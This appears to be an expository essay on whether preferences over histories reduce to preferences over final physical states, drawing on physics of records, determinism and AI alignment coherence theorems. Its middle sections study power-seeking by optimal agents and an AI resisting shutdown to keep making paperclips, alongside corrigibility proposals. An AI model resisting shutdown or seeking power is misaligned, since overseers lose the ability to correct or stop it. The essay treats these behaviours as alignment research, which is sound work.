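In his model, heavy balls fly around a room where several pendulums hang almost still. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum, which swings widely until friction stops it. Anyone who walks in and sees one pendulum swinging can infer that a ball hit it a little while ago. They need to know only that the balls are fast and the pendulums are normally near rest, not where any particular ball is.

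Rovelli treats the energy of the balls and the pendulums as two temperatures, *T*ₑ for the environment (the balls) and *T*ₘ for the memory (the pendulums). If these temperatures were equal, a collision would be as likely to slow a pendulum down as to set it swinging, and a swinging pendulum wouldn't be a trace of anything. He finds that three conditions are sufficient for traces:

- The environment is hotter than the memory.
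- The two interact so rarely that their temperatures take a long time to even out.
- The memory settles down slowly enough for a trace to last.

Meteorites and the moon's surface meet these conditions, as do walkers and wet sand. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Rovelli suspects that differences in pressure or chemical composition can play the same role as a difference in temperature. In Mlodinow and Brun's vessel, for instance, the imbalance is that one chamber is more crowded than the other.

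He also derives a limit on how much information such traces can hold. When an amount of energy Δ*E* passes from the hotter system to the colder one and dissipates there, entropy rises by

Δ*S* = Δ*E*/*T*ₘ − Δ*E*/*T*ₑ.

Let τₘ be the time the memory takes to settle, and τₑₘ the time the two systems take to reach the same temperature. At any moment, the traces that haven't yet faded hold roughly the energy that arrived within the last τₘ. If *C* is the memory's heat capacity and the environment is too large to cool noticeably, this energy is

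Δ*E* = *C*(*T*ₑ − *T*ₘ)(1 − exp(−τₘ/τₑₘ)).

Rovelli argues that the information in the traces has to come from somewhere, and that the increase in entropy is the only possible source. Substituting the second equation into the first and dividing by Boltzmann's constant *k* gives the limit on the information *I*:

*I* < *C*(*T*ₑ − *T*ₘ)² / (*kT*ₑ*T*ₘ) × (1 − exp(−τₘ/τₑₘ)).

For example, a quarter of a gram of water at 300 kelvin has a heat capacity of about one joule per kelvin. If its surroundings are at 310 kelvin and traces last a hundredth of the time the temperatures take to even out, the traces can hold at most about 10¹⁸ bits. Specifying the exact microstate of the water would take roughly 10²³ bits, about 100,000 times as many.

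The conditions for traces are common because much of the universe is far from equilibrium. After its first few minutes, the universe expanded so quickly that hydrogen and helium fell out of equilibrium with each other, and they have stayed that way since. Stars release some of the energy stored in this imbalance when they fuse hydrogen into helium, and that energy supports life on Earth. Rovelli returns to this mechanism in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), describing it as a way of turning low entropy into macroscopic information, including the memories in our brains.

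Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, conjectures that almost any motion of a sufficiently complex system obeys the second law, in either direction of time, under some choice of macroscopic quantities. Entropy would then have been low in the past because of the particular quantities through which we interact with the world. An agent that interacted with very different quantities might not find the same records, or might find that they pointed the other way in time. This remains a conjecture, and the rest of the case for records doesn't depend on it.

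### Many copies of one event

The commenter's claim about manipulation requires not only that records be common, but that a single event have many of them. The physicist Wojciech Zurek developed an account of this multiplication of records, called quantum Darwinism, which describes how interactions copy information about a system into its surroundings.

The simplest model uses qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1. One qubit is the system, and four others, all starting at 0, are its environment. An interaction flips each environment qubit only if the system is in state 1. Afterward, all five qubits match, so four people could each check a different environment qubit and agree on whether the system is in 0 or 1.

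A qubit can also be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1 with weights *c*₀ and *c*₁. The same interaction then produces

*c*₀|00000⟩ + *c*₁|11111⟩.

Within each term, the environment qubits still match the system. The interaction copies the distinction between 0 and 1 but doesn't produce separate copies of the original superposition. Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2016), in *The Objective past of a quantum universe*, explain that an environment can repeatedly copy only events that correspond to fully distinguishable states.

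To hold a record, the environment must also start in a ready state. Riedel and colleagues describe an environment qubit that starts out completely random but matched with a partner qubit elsewhere. If the system is in state 0, the two stay matched, and if it is in state 1, they end up opposite. As with the log written over unknown digits, the system's state can be read from the two qubits together but not from either alone.

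The number of particles an object affects is a poor guide to the number of records it leaves. Air molecules are usually better than light at destroying superpositions of large objects, but they keep colliding with one another, which scrambles the information they carry until no small group of molecules holds it. Photons bounce off an object and don't scatter from each other. Riedel and colleagues conclude that we get most of our information about the world from photons, even though air interacts with things more strongly. The light must also come from some directions more than others. Sunlight can carry records of an object, but the uniform glow inside an oven destroys superpositions without leaving any local record.

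The same work distinguishes formal records from accessible ones. Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle showed that, under certain conditions, the quantum state of the whole universe must contain a record of its history. But their argument guarantees only one record, which will generally be a complicated property of the whole universe that nobody inside it could measure. Many people can find out what happened only if small, separate parts of the world each contain enough information about it.

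### Records of things that no longer exist

Physicists usually formulate quantum Darwinism in terms of records of a system's current state. But dinosaur fossils are evidence of animals that no longer exist, so Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, defines redundancy for past events.

Let *X* be the event, such as which of two states a system was in yesterday, and let *H*(*X*) be our uncertainty about it, which is one bit if both are equally likely. Let *R* be the result of reading a group of fragments of the environment today, and let *I*(*X*:*R*) be how much this reading reduces that uncertainty. An event has redundant records if *I*(*X*:*R*) is close to *H*(*X*) for groups that are reasonably large but much smaller than the whole environment.

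In Strasberg's simplest example, a further interaction resets the system qubit after the environment has copied it. The environment then carries no information about the system's current state, so quantum Darwinism in its usual form no longer applies. But each environment qubit still records the system's state before the reset.

Two more realistic models behave the same way. One is a leaky cavity containing light, which Strasberg represents as an oscillator connected to 1,000 others. As the cavity loses energy, the surrounding oscillators lose their correlation with its current state but keep their information about how it started. The other is based on an experiment in Serge Haroche's laboratory, where atoms pass one by one through a microwave cavity. Strasberg simulates 4,000 atoms passing through a cavity that starts in a superposition of zero and two photons and gradually empties. He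 follows several groups of eight atoms and finds that once a group has passed through, its information about the original number of photons stays constant, even after the cavity is practically empty. The information lasts until some process outside the model disturbs the atoms.

Strasberg concludes that redundant records of the past are more widespread than quantum Darwinism suggests. Its standard models require quite special interactions, which prevent a system from reaching thermal equilibrium with its surroundings. Most real systems do reach equilibrium, and records of the past can survive the process. He also proves that redundancy makes the probabilities of past events behave classically, which connects redundancy to the theory of decoherent histories.

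His definition of redundancy counts only copies that add information. In one of his examples, every environment qubit is almost perfectly correlated with the past event, but the qubits are either all right or all wrong together. Reading a second qubit adds nothing to reading the first, so there is no redundancy however many qubits there are. By contrast, if nine records are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

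The commenter's claim about manipulation depends partly on whether the records are independent. A hundred newspapers that reprint the same agency report may amount to one record, and someone who corrupted the report before it went out would falsify all hundred. Altering every trace of a public event is much harder when the traces formed independently, such as photographs, bank transfers and witnesses' memories.

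Records can also be plentiful without repeated copying. Strasberg calls large events that leave many traces "macroevents". Photons of the cosmic microwave background have been traveling since electrons and protons first combined, about 13.5 billion years ago, and they carry information about the universe at that time. A light detector turns the arrival of one photon into a large electrical signal and destroys the photon. Fossils are another example. They are good evidence about *Tyrannosaurus rex* as a species, but the estimates Strasberg cites for the recovery rate range from one fossil per 16,000 individuals to one per 80 million. For a preference about what happened to a particular animal, there would almost always be no fossil to use as evidence.

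### What the eye can read

Strasberg examines scattered light, the standard example of quantum Darwinism. The calculations he discusses concern a sphere much smaller than the wavelength of the light, in a superposition of two positions much less than a wavelength apart. For visible light, with a wavelength of about 500 nanometers, the sphere would have to be smaller than a virus. Its position affects the phase of the scattered light, meaning where each wave is in its cycle. The light may carry many copies of the information about the sphere's position, but the phase differences are far too small for the human eye to detect.

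Everyday objects are much larger than a wavelength of light, and we see them by ordinary reflection. Their position, color and brightness affect the light in ways that eyes and cameras can detect. Light that has traveled a distance *d* shows where the object was a time *d*/*c* earlier, where *c* is the speed of light, so light farther from the object records earlier moments of its history. Strasberg thinks both mechanisms may contribute to what we see, but he argues that neither the number of copies nor their total information determines whether a human being can use them. He therefore holds that redundancy is necessary but not sufficient for objectivity, by which he means that different observers can agree about what happened.

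If the seventy-year-old woman told her lie by a sunlit window, light reflecting off her moving lips may have carried many copies of information about it into the street, but this helps no one unless somebody saw or filmed her.

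## The view that the distinction survives the physical equivalence

Some people grant that an exact description of the world in 2050 would determine everything that happened before then, but still think that preferences over states and preferences over histories differ in an important way. They argue mainly that an agent that wants the world to be a certain way in 2050 acts differently from one that wants to behave a certain way until then, however we describe their preferences. The argument draws on a small theorem about agents that care only about how things end.

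### Working backward from the final state

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a coherence result that doesn't involve trades or anyone exploiting the agent. They use a deterministic Markov decision process, where the state and action together determine the next state. Only the state at a final time *T* has any value. The agent's policy can depend on the time and the current state, but the agent has no memory outside the state.

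If every final state is equally good, every policy is optimal, because nothing the agent does matters. Wentworth and Lorell show that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case. Their example is a policy of always staying put in a world where the agent could move from any state to any other. A robot would follow this policy if it could get from any room of an apartment to any other within a minute but never moved. If the policy is optimal, ending in the kitchen must be at least as good as ending in the bedroom, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could go to the bedroom. It also stays in the bedroom when it could go to the kitchen, so the bedroom must be at least as good as the kitchen. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so all the rooms must be equally good.

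The conflict appears only when we compare what the robot would do from different starting points. Watching it once wouldn't be enough, because a robot that starts in the kitchen and stays there may simply value being in the kitchen.

The general proof works backward from the end. Wentworth explains the method in a companion essay, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, with a ten-turn game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and can change it in a few fixed ways each turn, and the score depends only on the final number. If the score is the final number itself, holding 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because the player can add 2. On an earlier turn, a player who holds 23 can keep it or move to 22, 25 or 70, so 23 is worth as much as the best of those four numbers will be worth on the next turn. The same rule applies however the final numbers are scored.

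In symbols, let *V*(*S*, *T*) be the value of the final state *S*. At earlier times,

*V*(*S*, *t*) = max *V*(*S*′, *t* + 1),

where the maximum is over all the states *S*′ that the agent can reach from *S* in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value available. Now take two different states from which the agent could go to either A or B, and suppose that the policy picks A from one of them and B from the other. Picking A is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and picking B is optimal only if B is worth at least as much as A. So A and B must have the same value.

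If the policy goes on to reach the final state X from A and the final state Y from B, then X and Y must be equally good too. These equalities can form chains, so if Y must also be as good as Z, then X must be as good as Z. When such chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where they are all equally good. When the chains leave at least two separate groups, Wentworth and Lorell show how to rank the groups so that the policy is optimal for unequal values. The result also covers policies that make small mistakes. If the policy never gives up more than ε in a single choice, an inconsistent choice between A and B means that their values differ by at most ε.

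The theorem would fail if the agent could earn rewards along the way, because Shah's recipe of rewarding an agent for whatever it does would then make any policy optimal. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but far fewer fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, an agent's behavior is informative during periods when it earns no reward for what happens. In reply to a commenter, Wentworth said that the theorem extends to goals that concern one intermediate date as well as the end, as long as there is plenty of "empty space" in between.

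### When no two paths meet

The proof compares two different states from which the agent can reach the same next state, so it works only if paths can merge. Byrnes pointed out in the comments that this condition can fail. Suppose the agent always starts in the same state, and the graph of possible states is a tree, meaning that its branches never rejoin. Then only one path leads to each final state. Whatever path the agent takes is the best way to reach its final state, because it's the only way, and an observer can always suppose that the agent wanted to end up there.

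This is true even if we consider what the agent would do in states it never visits. We can give each final state one point for every step at which the path to it agrees with the agent's policy. Only one path leads to each final state, so the score depends only on the final state. From any point in the tree, following the policy adds the most points, so the policy is optimal. This is Shah's recipe, but with a utility function over final states. It works for the robot that only twitches, and for staying put if the state includes a count of the moves so far and where they led.

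If the laws are reversible and each sequence of choices produces a different complete state, as with the bit and the blank tape, then the graph of microstates is a tree of this kind and the theorem rules out nothing. Wentworth accepted that Byrnes was technically correct, but added that the theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state, which no real agent does at the microscopic level.

### Two doors and two prize rooms

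Another commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* checked their understanding of the condition with an example. A visitor enters a building by the front door or the side door and then goes to Prize Room A or Prize Room B. Both rooms can be reached from either door. A visitor who goes straight ahead reaches A from the front door and B from the side door.

Suppose that room A is worth 5 and room B is worth 4. If the final state records only which room the visitor is in, the visitor should choose A from either door. Choosing A from the front door and B from the side door can be optimal only if the two rooms are equally good. Of the four possible policies, only "always A" and "always B" can be optimal for a visitor who isn't indifferent between the rooms.

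Now let the state include the visitor's route, and add the commenter's bonus of 3 for going straight.

| Route | Value if the state is only the room | Value if the state includes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Front door to A (straight) | 5 | 8 |
| Front door to B | 4 | 4 |
| Side door to A | 5 | 5 |
| Side door to B (straight) | 4 | 7 |

The best policy is now to choose A from the front door and B from the side door. We couldn't have added the bonus to either room in the first version, because a visitor can reach each room either by going straight or by turning. With four final states instead of two, any of the four policies can be optimal for a visitor with suitable preferences.

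The commenter concluded that policies have to be coherent in this sense only when the outcome remains but the information about which decision the agent made is gone. Wentworth agreed. So to apply the theorem to the real world, we have to decide whether different routes lead to the same state.

### The little finger

Byrnes considers someone who prefers never to use their little finger. This preference can be translated into one about the world in 2050, but it then becomes a condition on the exact speeds of individual air molecules that is too long for anyone to write down.

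He calls the equivalence a technicality because in practice many different routes lead to the same end, "as far as anyone can measure it". A letter reads the same whether or not its author used a little finger to type it, and someone who cares about a ledger's final entries can do as they like for years and then alter it. If we describe the world by what people can measure, different histories end in the same state and the theorem applies. Suppose someone refuses to type with their little finger, which slows them down, so they finish fewer letters by 2050. If they cared only about how many letters there were in 2050, they would use the finger, so their refusal shows that they care about something else.

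Byrnes also makes a more general argument about behavior in the comments on his essay about corrigibility. He compares three agents, which care about the world in ten years, the world in five seconds, and what they are doing right now. If we saw the first agent acting optimally, we could be confident that it had some goal for the distant future, even if we couldn't tell which one. It would almost certainly try to gain power, because power helps with most distant goals. The five-second agent would look much less like it had a distant goal, especially if it got new preferences every five seconds, and the agent that cares only about its current action wouldn't look that way at all.

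We can see why by counting outcomes. An agent can enter either a hall or a cell whose door locks behind it. From the hall, it chooses one of three doors and then one of three more, so it can end up in any of nine rooms. In the cell, it also makes two choices among three options, but they only affect how it waves its arms. We know that the agent cares where it is at some particular time, but we don't know which places it likes, so we treat the values of the places as independent random numbers.

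| When the agent cares where it is | Places it could be | Chance that it chooses the hall |
|---|---|---|
| After its first move | Cell or hall | 1 in 2 |
| After one more choice | Cell or 3 places beyond the hall | 3 in 4 |
| At the end | Cell or 9 rooms | 9 in 10 |

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a much more general result of this kind for MDPs. It shows that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries.

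Beal and Smith found something similar in chess. They gave a program an evaluation function that assigned random values to positions, and versions that searched deeper consistently beat those that searched less. The highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the program favored positions that gave its own pieces more moves. Having more moves is also useful in real chess.

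### The same goals over microstates

Counting final microstates changes the number of possible endings. Each way the agent can wave its arms in the cell moves the air differently, so the cell has nine microscopically different endings, and the hall also leads to nine. If the agent's values are random across all eighteen, it chooses the hall only half the time. So we can't predict whether the agent will keep its options open just from knowing that it cares about the final microstate.

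Turner reached the same conclusion in later work on utility functions over complete sequences of actions and observations. The optimal policy for a randomly chosen function of this kind would tend to look like random twitching. Turner noted that a reversible world is essentially a case of this if the agent can observe the world completely. Without complete observation, reversibility alone doesn't eliminate the tendency to seek power.

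A critic of this work objected that one could take any environment and add a device that only logs the agent's actions. Every state would then have only one possible past, but it would be strange if a useless log stopped an ambitious agent from seeking power. Turner replied that most of the goals the log makes possible give no reason to seek power, but that people would rarely give an agent such goals. They are likely to choose goals that don't depend on the log. If the agent in our example cares only about rooms, it values all nine microscopic endings in the cell equally, so it still chooses the hall nine times out of ten, however finely we describe the world.

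This supports Byrnes's position. A wish for many paperclips in 2050 and a wish never to use one's little finger can both be written as preferences over microstates. The paperclip preference depends on almost no microscopic differences, while the little-finger preference does depend on them. Writing the preferences this way doesn't change anyone's choices, so it gives us no more reason to expect the person who avoids using a little finger to act like someone with a plan for 2050.

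But his argument doesn't draw the line exactly between states and histories. Turner also considered utility functions over sequences of observations, which are a kind of history-based preference, and found that they can favor power more strongly than preferences over final states do. In one example, an agent flips pixels in a four-pixel image for fifty steps, and one possible first move would end its influence. For any goal that concerns only the final image, at least 16 out of every 17 rearranged versions of the goal favor avoiding this move. For goals that concern the whole sequence of images, the ratio is more than 10²⁹ to one, because avoiding the move allows that many more sequences.

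Even a wish never to do something can lead to planning. A person desperate never to use their little finger might go to great lengths to make sure nobody could ever force them to. Byrnes's case is clearest when an agent cares about its present action, such as telling the truth now. In later comments on *Consequentialism and Corrigibility*, he described the distinction in a way that fits that case better. He wrote that an agent that cares about the universe in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still counts as having preferences purely about future states. On this description, the distinction depends on whether events during the course of action play a large part in the decision.

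One commenter doubted that unstable preferences about the next five seconds are preferences, since the behavior they produce is too incoherent to interpret. Byrnes replied that he was thinking of an agent that compares possible plans, and that its preferences are part of how it compares them, not something an observer infers from its behavior. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, describe coherence in terms of revealed preferences, which can be inferred from an agent's choices. Two agents that always make the same choices have the same revealed preferences, but one might check each plan for uses of the little finger while the other calculates where the air molecules will be in 2050. These are different agents on Byrnes's understanding of preferences.

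### Where the paths merge

One reply to Byrnes is that paths merge only in our descriptions of the world. As a commenter on the theorem puts it, "the territory has no cycles but any map of it does". The map is our description of the world, and a cycle is two routes that separate and later meet. A small nudge can grow into a measurable difference, but nobody can predict the result. So any usable model of an agent's choices has to contain merging paths, even if the world doesn't.

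Another participant argued that paths merge in the world too, because very different algorithms can compute the same function. The first commenter answered that a function is an abstraction and so belongs to the map. For complete states, this answer seems right. Two programs that sort a list by different methods produce the same list, but they heat the processor differently, and under reversible laws that difference never goes away. However, although we can choose to compare the lists and ignore the heat, we don't choose whether the lists match, and one of the programs may have a bug.

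Merging depends on the description used, but that doesn't make it arbitrary or unimportant. Byrnes claimed only that routes meet as far as anyone can measure. But the butterfly effect is a problem even for this claim. If moving a finger changes the weather in 2050, the two futures differ in ways a rain gauge could measure, so the routes don't rejoin even in a fairly coarse description.

A small choice may change the distant weather without changing anyone's forecast of it. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, the chance of rain on January 1, 2050 is 30% whether or not a person uses their little finger today. A preference about rain on that day then gives them no reason to choose either way, even though the choice may determine whether it rains. The paths merge in the sense that the person assigns the same probabilities to both when deciding. For an agent that could calculate the weather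 from a finger movement, the paths would stay separate. Byrnes's claim therefore applies to agents with limited powers of prediction, which probably includes any agent that people could build.

### Whether a preference about history is empty

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth calls utility functions over whole trajectories uninteresting in general because, as Shah argued, any behavior fits some such function. In a comment, Byrnes objects that this suggests a false choice between an agent that coherently pursues a long-term goal and something as uninteresting as a rock. He gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honor and integrity.

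Both points are reasonable. If we know that Bob cares about honor, we can predict that he won't cheat a friend to pay off his debt, and that prediction would be wrong if he did. So a particular history-based preference isn't empty just because every behavior fits some history-based preference.

A commenter on the toy theorem made a similar criticism of preferences over states. They argued that we can portray any system as optimizing something far away if we describe the world unusually enough, so calling an agent a long-term optimizer is informative only if we first fix the properties that count. Wentworth disagreed, saying the theorem needs only a notion of distance in space and time, not a list of resources. This is true of the proof, which works for any MDP with merging paths. But anyone applying the theorem to a physical system still has to choose its states, and if they choose microstates,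 there may be no merging paths.

### Designs that refer to histories

Byrnes had a practical reason for keeping the distinction. He proposed an AI that would rate each plan on whether there will ultimately be many paperclips and whether humans will remain in control, then choose a plan that does well on both. The second criterion concerns what happens throughout the plan. One could restate it as a criterion about the world's microstate in 2050, but the AI would still make the same choices and be no more likely to seize power.

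Allowing preferences over histories does not solve the problem of control either. A commenter on *Consequentialism and Corrigibility* pointed out that earlier technical papers on the subject had used them. In one, utility depended on the AI's first action, an observation and its second action, which together made up the complete history of a three-step scenario. Another critic challenged Byrnes to define "the humans will remain in control" mathematically, at least in a toy environment. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts. He said he had meant to answer an argument that this line of research was doomed, not to present a plan that would work, and that he had become somewhat more skeptical of the approach since writing the essay.

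The philosopher Elliott Thornley developed a more precise proposal in 2025. He defines a trajectory as, roughly, a possible life of an artificial agent, meaning the sequence of states and actions until someone shuts it down. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". An agent has a preference, in his sense, if it would reliably choose one option over the other. If it has no preference, it chooses at random.

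With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose an agent makes paperclips, and people may shut it down after one day or after two. It can spend a little effort to make the early shutdown less likely.

| | Chance of shutdown after one day | Paperclips if one day | Paperclips if two days |
|---|---|---|---|
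| Allow shutdown | 90% | 10 | 30 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 9 | 29 |

An ordinary paperclip maximizer resists shutdown because it expects to make 27 paperclips if it resists and only 12 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. It would make one fewer paperclip by resisting, whether it runs for one day or two, so it allows shutdown. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't change the probability of shutdown at any moment.

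An agent that satisfies POST therefore won't reliably give up paperclips to stay switched on. The reversible equivalence doesn't weaken this prediction. Two lives of different lengths lead to different microstates, so we could restate POST as a condition on final microstates, and the agent would make the same choices. It would be much simpler to add the shutdown date to the state, as the chess programmer adds a castling flag.

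The proposal depends on the agent's past in another way. Suppose the agent has no preference between a one-day life with 11 paperclips and a two-day life, or between that two-day life and a one-day life with 10 paperclips. It could trade the first for the second and then the second for the third, ending up with one paperclip fewer than it could have had. Thornley answers that the agent can plan to refuse the life with 10 paperclips once it has given up the one with 11, and stick to that plan.

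Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes a choice between two options depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that, for building safe agents, it matters only that such behavior is possible. An agent in Wentworth and Lorell's model could behave this way only if the state included a record of the earlier offer. The two situations would then be different states, like Prize Room A reached by different doors.

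During training, however, the agent must not have a record of the trajectory lengths it chose before. Thornley's method gives it a lower reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, which encourages it to vary its choices. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so he uses a POMDP in which the agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices. If it could work them out from the present state, it could alternate between short and long trajectories and would never have to learn to choose at random.

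## Whether the laws of physics let the present fix the past

Translating histories into final states requires that two different pasts never lead to the same complete present. A law that meets this requirement is deterministic toward the past. Susskind expects every proper law of physics to meet it, but classical mechanics and general relativity both have exceptions, and in quantum theory, whether the requirement holds depends on what happens during a measurement.

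### Symmetry in time is a different property

Physicists also call a law reversible if it allows the reverse of every process it allows. A film of billiard balls on a frictionless table shows motion that obeys Newton's laws whether we play the film forward or backward. Playing it backward reverses every ball's velocity, so the backward film shows different complete states, not the same states in a different order.

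The translation doesn't need this kind of symmetry. In *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, Farr and Reutlinger (2013) describe a law that makes a quantity grow by one unit every second. A backward film would show the quantity shrinking, which the law forbids. But if the quantity is 2 now, it must have been 1 a second ago, so the present still fixes the past. They also mention that experiments on neutral K-mesons, a kind of unstable particle, suggest that the real laws aren't perfectly symmetric in time. That asymmetry wouldn't prevent the translation either.

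A time-symmetric law can also fail to determine the past. Suppose a counter moves up or down by one every second, with equal probability. A film of it would look equally typical played forward or backward, but a counter now at 7 could have been at either 6 or 8 a second earlier.

A time-symmetric law that allows each complete state only one possible future also allows it only one possible past. If two different pasts led to the same state, running both in reverse would give one state two possible futures. So if a time-symmetric theory such as Newton's fails to fix the past, it must also fail to fix the future for some state.

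### Two worlds made of cells

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, takes place on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A two-by-two square of live cells never changes. Three live cells in an L shape turn into the same square after one step, because the missing corner has three live neighbors.

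Someone who knows the state of every cell and the exact law still can't tell whether the square has always been there, so a preference for squares that have always been squares can't be restated as a preference about the present grid.

Tomkow, in *Counterfactuals, Irreversible Laws, and the Direction of Time*, discusses a different world, which consists of a single row of cells. Under its law, Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbors differ and 0 if they match. The cells at the ends treat the missing neighbor as a 0. If a row of four cells reads *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the next row is

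*a*′ = *b*, *b*′ = *a* ⊕ *c*, *c*′ = *b* ⊕ *d*, *d*′ = *c*,

where *x* ⊕ *y* is 1 if *x* and *y* differ and 0 if they match. The new value of an inner cell doesn't reveal the old values of its neighbors. If *b*′ is 1, for example, either *a* or *c* may have been the 1. But the whole new row is enough to recover the old one:

*b* = *a*′, *c* = *d*′, *a* = *b*′ ⊕ *d*′, *d* = *a*′ ⊕ *c*′.

According to Tomkow, Rule 90 preserves the past for any even number of cells. Each end cell copies its neighbor, and we can work out the rest of the previous state from these copies. With three cells, the method fails because 101 and 000 both turn into 000.

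So a law can lose information at nearly every cell and still preserve it across the row. Tomkow compares this to Newton's billiard balls. The present velocity of one ball doesn't show how fast it was moving before its last collision, but the other balls carry the missing information.

### Where Newtonian mechanics loses the past

Even the complete state of a Newtonian system sometimes leaves its past open. Norton, in *The Dome*, describes a point-like mass on a frictionless dome. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by

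*h* = (2/3*g*) *r*^(3/2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a unit mass, gravity then produces an outward force of √*r*, so Newton's second law gives

d²*r*/d*t*² = √*r*.

A mass at rest at the top can stay there forever, since *r* = 0 satisfies the equation. But it can also sit still until an arbitrary time *T* and then slide off in any direction, with *r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 from then on. Norton uses this solution to show that Newton's laws don't always fix the future.

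The reversed solution matters more for the past. In it, the mass slides up the dome with *r* = (*T* − *t*)⁴/144, stops at the top at time *T*, and stays there. In Norton's units, a mass at distance 1 from the top that moves toward it at a speed of about 1.15 arrives after about 3.5 units of time. Once the mass has arrived, its position and velocity are the same whichever side it came from and however long ago it arrived, and the same as if it had always been there.

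Whether paths merge depends on the shape of the dome. On a hemisphere, a mass with just enough speed to reach the top slows so much that it never arrives, so paths don't merge. On Norton's dome, the force changes extremely quickly with distance near the top, which violates a condition that mathematicians use to prove that an equation has only one solution.

In an article also titled *The Dome*, Norton (2008) rejects the objections that his example uses an incomplete version of Newtonian physics, is unphysical, or relies on illegitimate idealizations. Other philosophers still doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. This dispute matters less for the real world, because the dome's curvature must be infinite at the top and no surface made of atoms has that shape.

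The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes other exceptions. If three identical point particles approach one another at angles of 120 degrees and collide at the same instant, Newton's laws allow them to fly apart in many different sets of directions. The same holds in reverse, so the directions in which they leave don't show the directions from which they came. Zhihong Xia also proved in 1992 that gravity among five bodies can accelerate some of them to infinity in a finite time. This is a problem for someone reconstructing the past, because the later state no longer includes the bodies that left. Philosophers usually worry about the reverse case, in which a "space invader" appears from infinity without warning.

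These cases involve point particles, infinite space or unlimited speeds. The Encyclopedia points out that it is hard to imagine a recognizable physics that avoids all such idealizations, so they are not a strong reason to dismiss the cases. A better reason to discount the dome and the triple collision is that both require an exact coincidence. An agent would ordinarily give such a coincidence a probability of zero, and it would then make no difference to expected utility.

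### A present forty light-years across in every direction

Special relativity rules out space invaders, objects that arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time, because nothing can travel faster than light. The same limit means that to work out what happened within a distance *R* of some point a time *t* ago, we generally need the present state of everything within *R* + *ct* of that point, where *c* is the speed of light.

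The woman of seventy told her lie forty years ago, so determining what happened in that room requires a complete description of everything within forty light-years of it. Some of the light that left through the window that day is now forty light-years away, and nothing can catch up with it. A description of every atom on Earth would omit that light.

The Encyclopedia illustrates the same point for the future. A woman looks up at Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier didn't fix her decision, because the starlight she saw was still outside the solar system then.

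Relativity also makes "the present" ambiguous. If one person walks past another at a meter per second, they will disagree by about three days over what is happening now in the Andromeda galaxy, some 2.5 million light-years away. This ambiguity does not harm the translation as long as we choose a complete slice of spacetime, called a Cauchy surface. The path of any possible particle or light ray, extended as far as possible in both directions, crosses such a surface exactly once, so anything that gets from the past to the future affects the state on it. If the theory's equations are well behaved, the complete state on a Cauchy surface fixes everything before and after it.

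General relativity allows spacetimes that have no Cauchy surface. In some, a person can travel into their own past, so their path may cross the same slice repeatedly. Others contain certain kinds of naked singularity, where the equations break down and no black hole hides the breakdown from the outside. Anything might come out of such a singularity or disappear into it. Some models of black holes also contain Cauchy horizons, surfaces beyond which data from outside no longer fix what happens.

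Physicists have tried to prove that collapsing stars never produce naked singularities in realistic conditions. The Encyclopedia reports that nobody has found a general and convincing proof of this hypothesis, known as "cosmic censorship". The premise that the present fixes the past therefore depends partly on an assumption about the shape of our spacetime, as well as on Einstein's equations.

### A quantum history and its final record

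A closed quantum system changes according to the Schrödinger equation. This change is unitary, meaning it preserves total probability and has an exact inverse, so the quantum state at one time fixes the state at any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Determinism* mentions theorems that establish this for most physically realistic systems. However, the theorems' conditions may be restrictive, and Norton has found a case where determinism fails.

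The quantum state isn't a list of events. Suppose electrons pass through a screen with two slits, and at some point beyond the screen the waves from the slits have amplitudes of 0.1 and −0.1. The probability of an electron arriving at a point is the square of the total amplitude. Each slit alone would give a probability of 0.01, but with both open the amplitudes cancel and the probability is zero. We can't get this result by adding the probability that the electron arrived there through the left slit to the probability that it arrived there through the right.

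The decoherent histories approach, which Robert Griffiths, Roland Omnès, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed, identifies sets of histories that have ordinary probabilities. A history is a series of answers to questions about the system at different times, such as which slit an electron passed through and where it landed. To find the probability of a history *α*, we let the initial state evolve until the first question, keep only the part that matches the history's answer, let that part evolve until the second question, and so on. The squared length of the final vector, ψ(*α*), is the probability *p*(*α*). A set of histories decoheres if these vectors are all at right angles to one another, which means that no two histories interfere.

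Halliwell (1999), in *Somewhere in the Universe*, explains a theorem of Gell-Mann and Hartle that connects such histories to the present. Suppose the initial state is pure, meaning that it is a single definite quantum state and not a random choice among several. The complete final state Ψ is the sum of all the remainders:

Ψ = ψ(*α*) + ψ(*β*) + ψ(*γ*) + …

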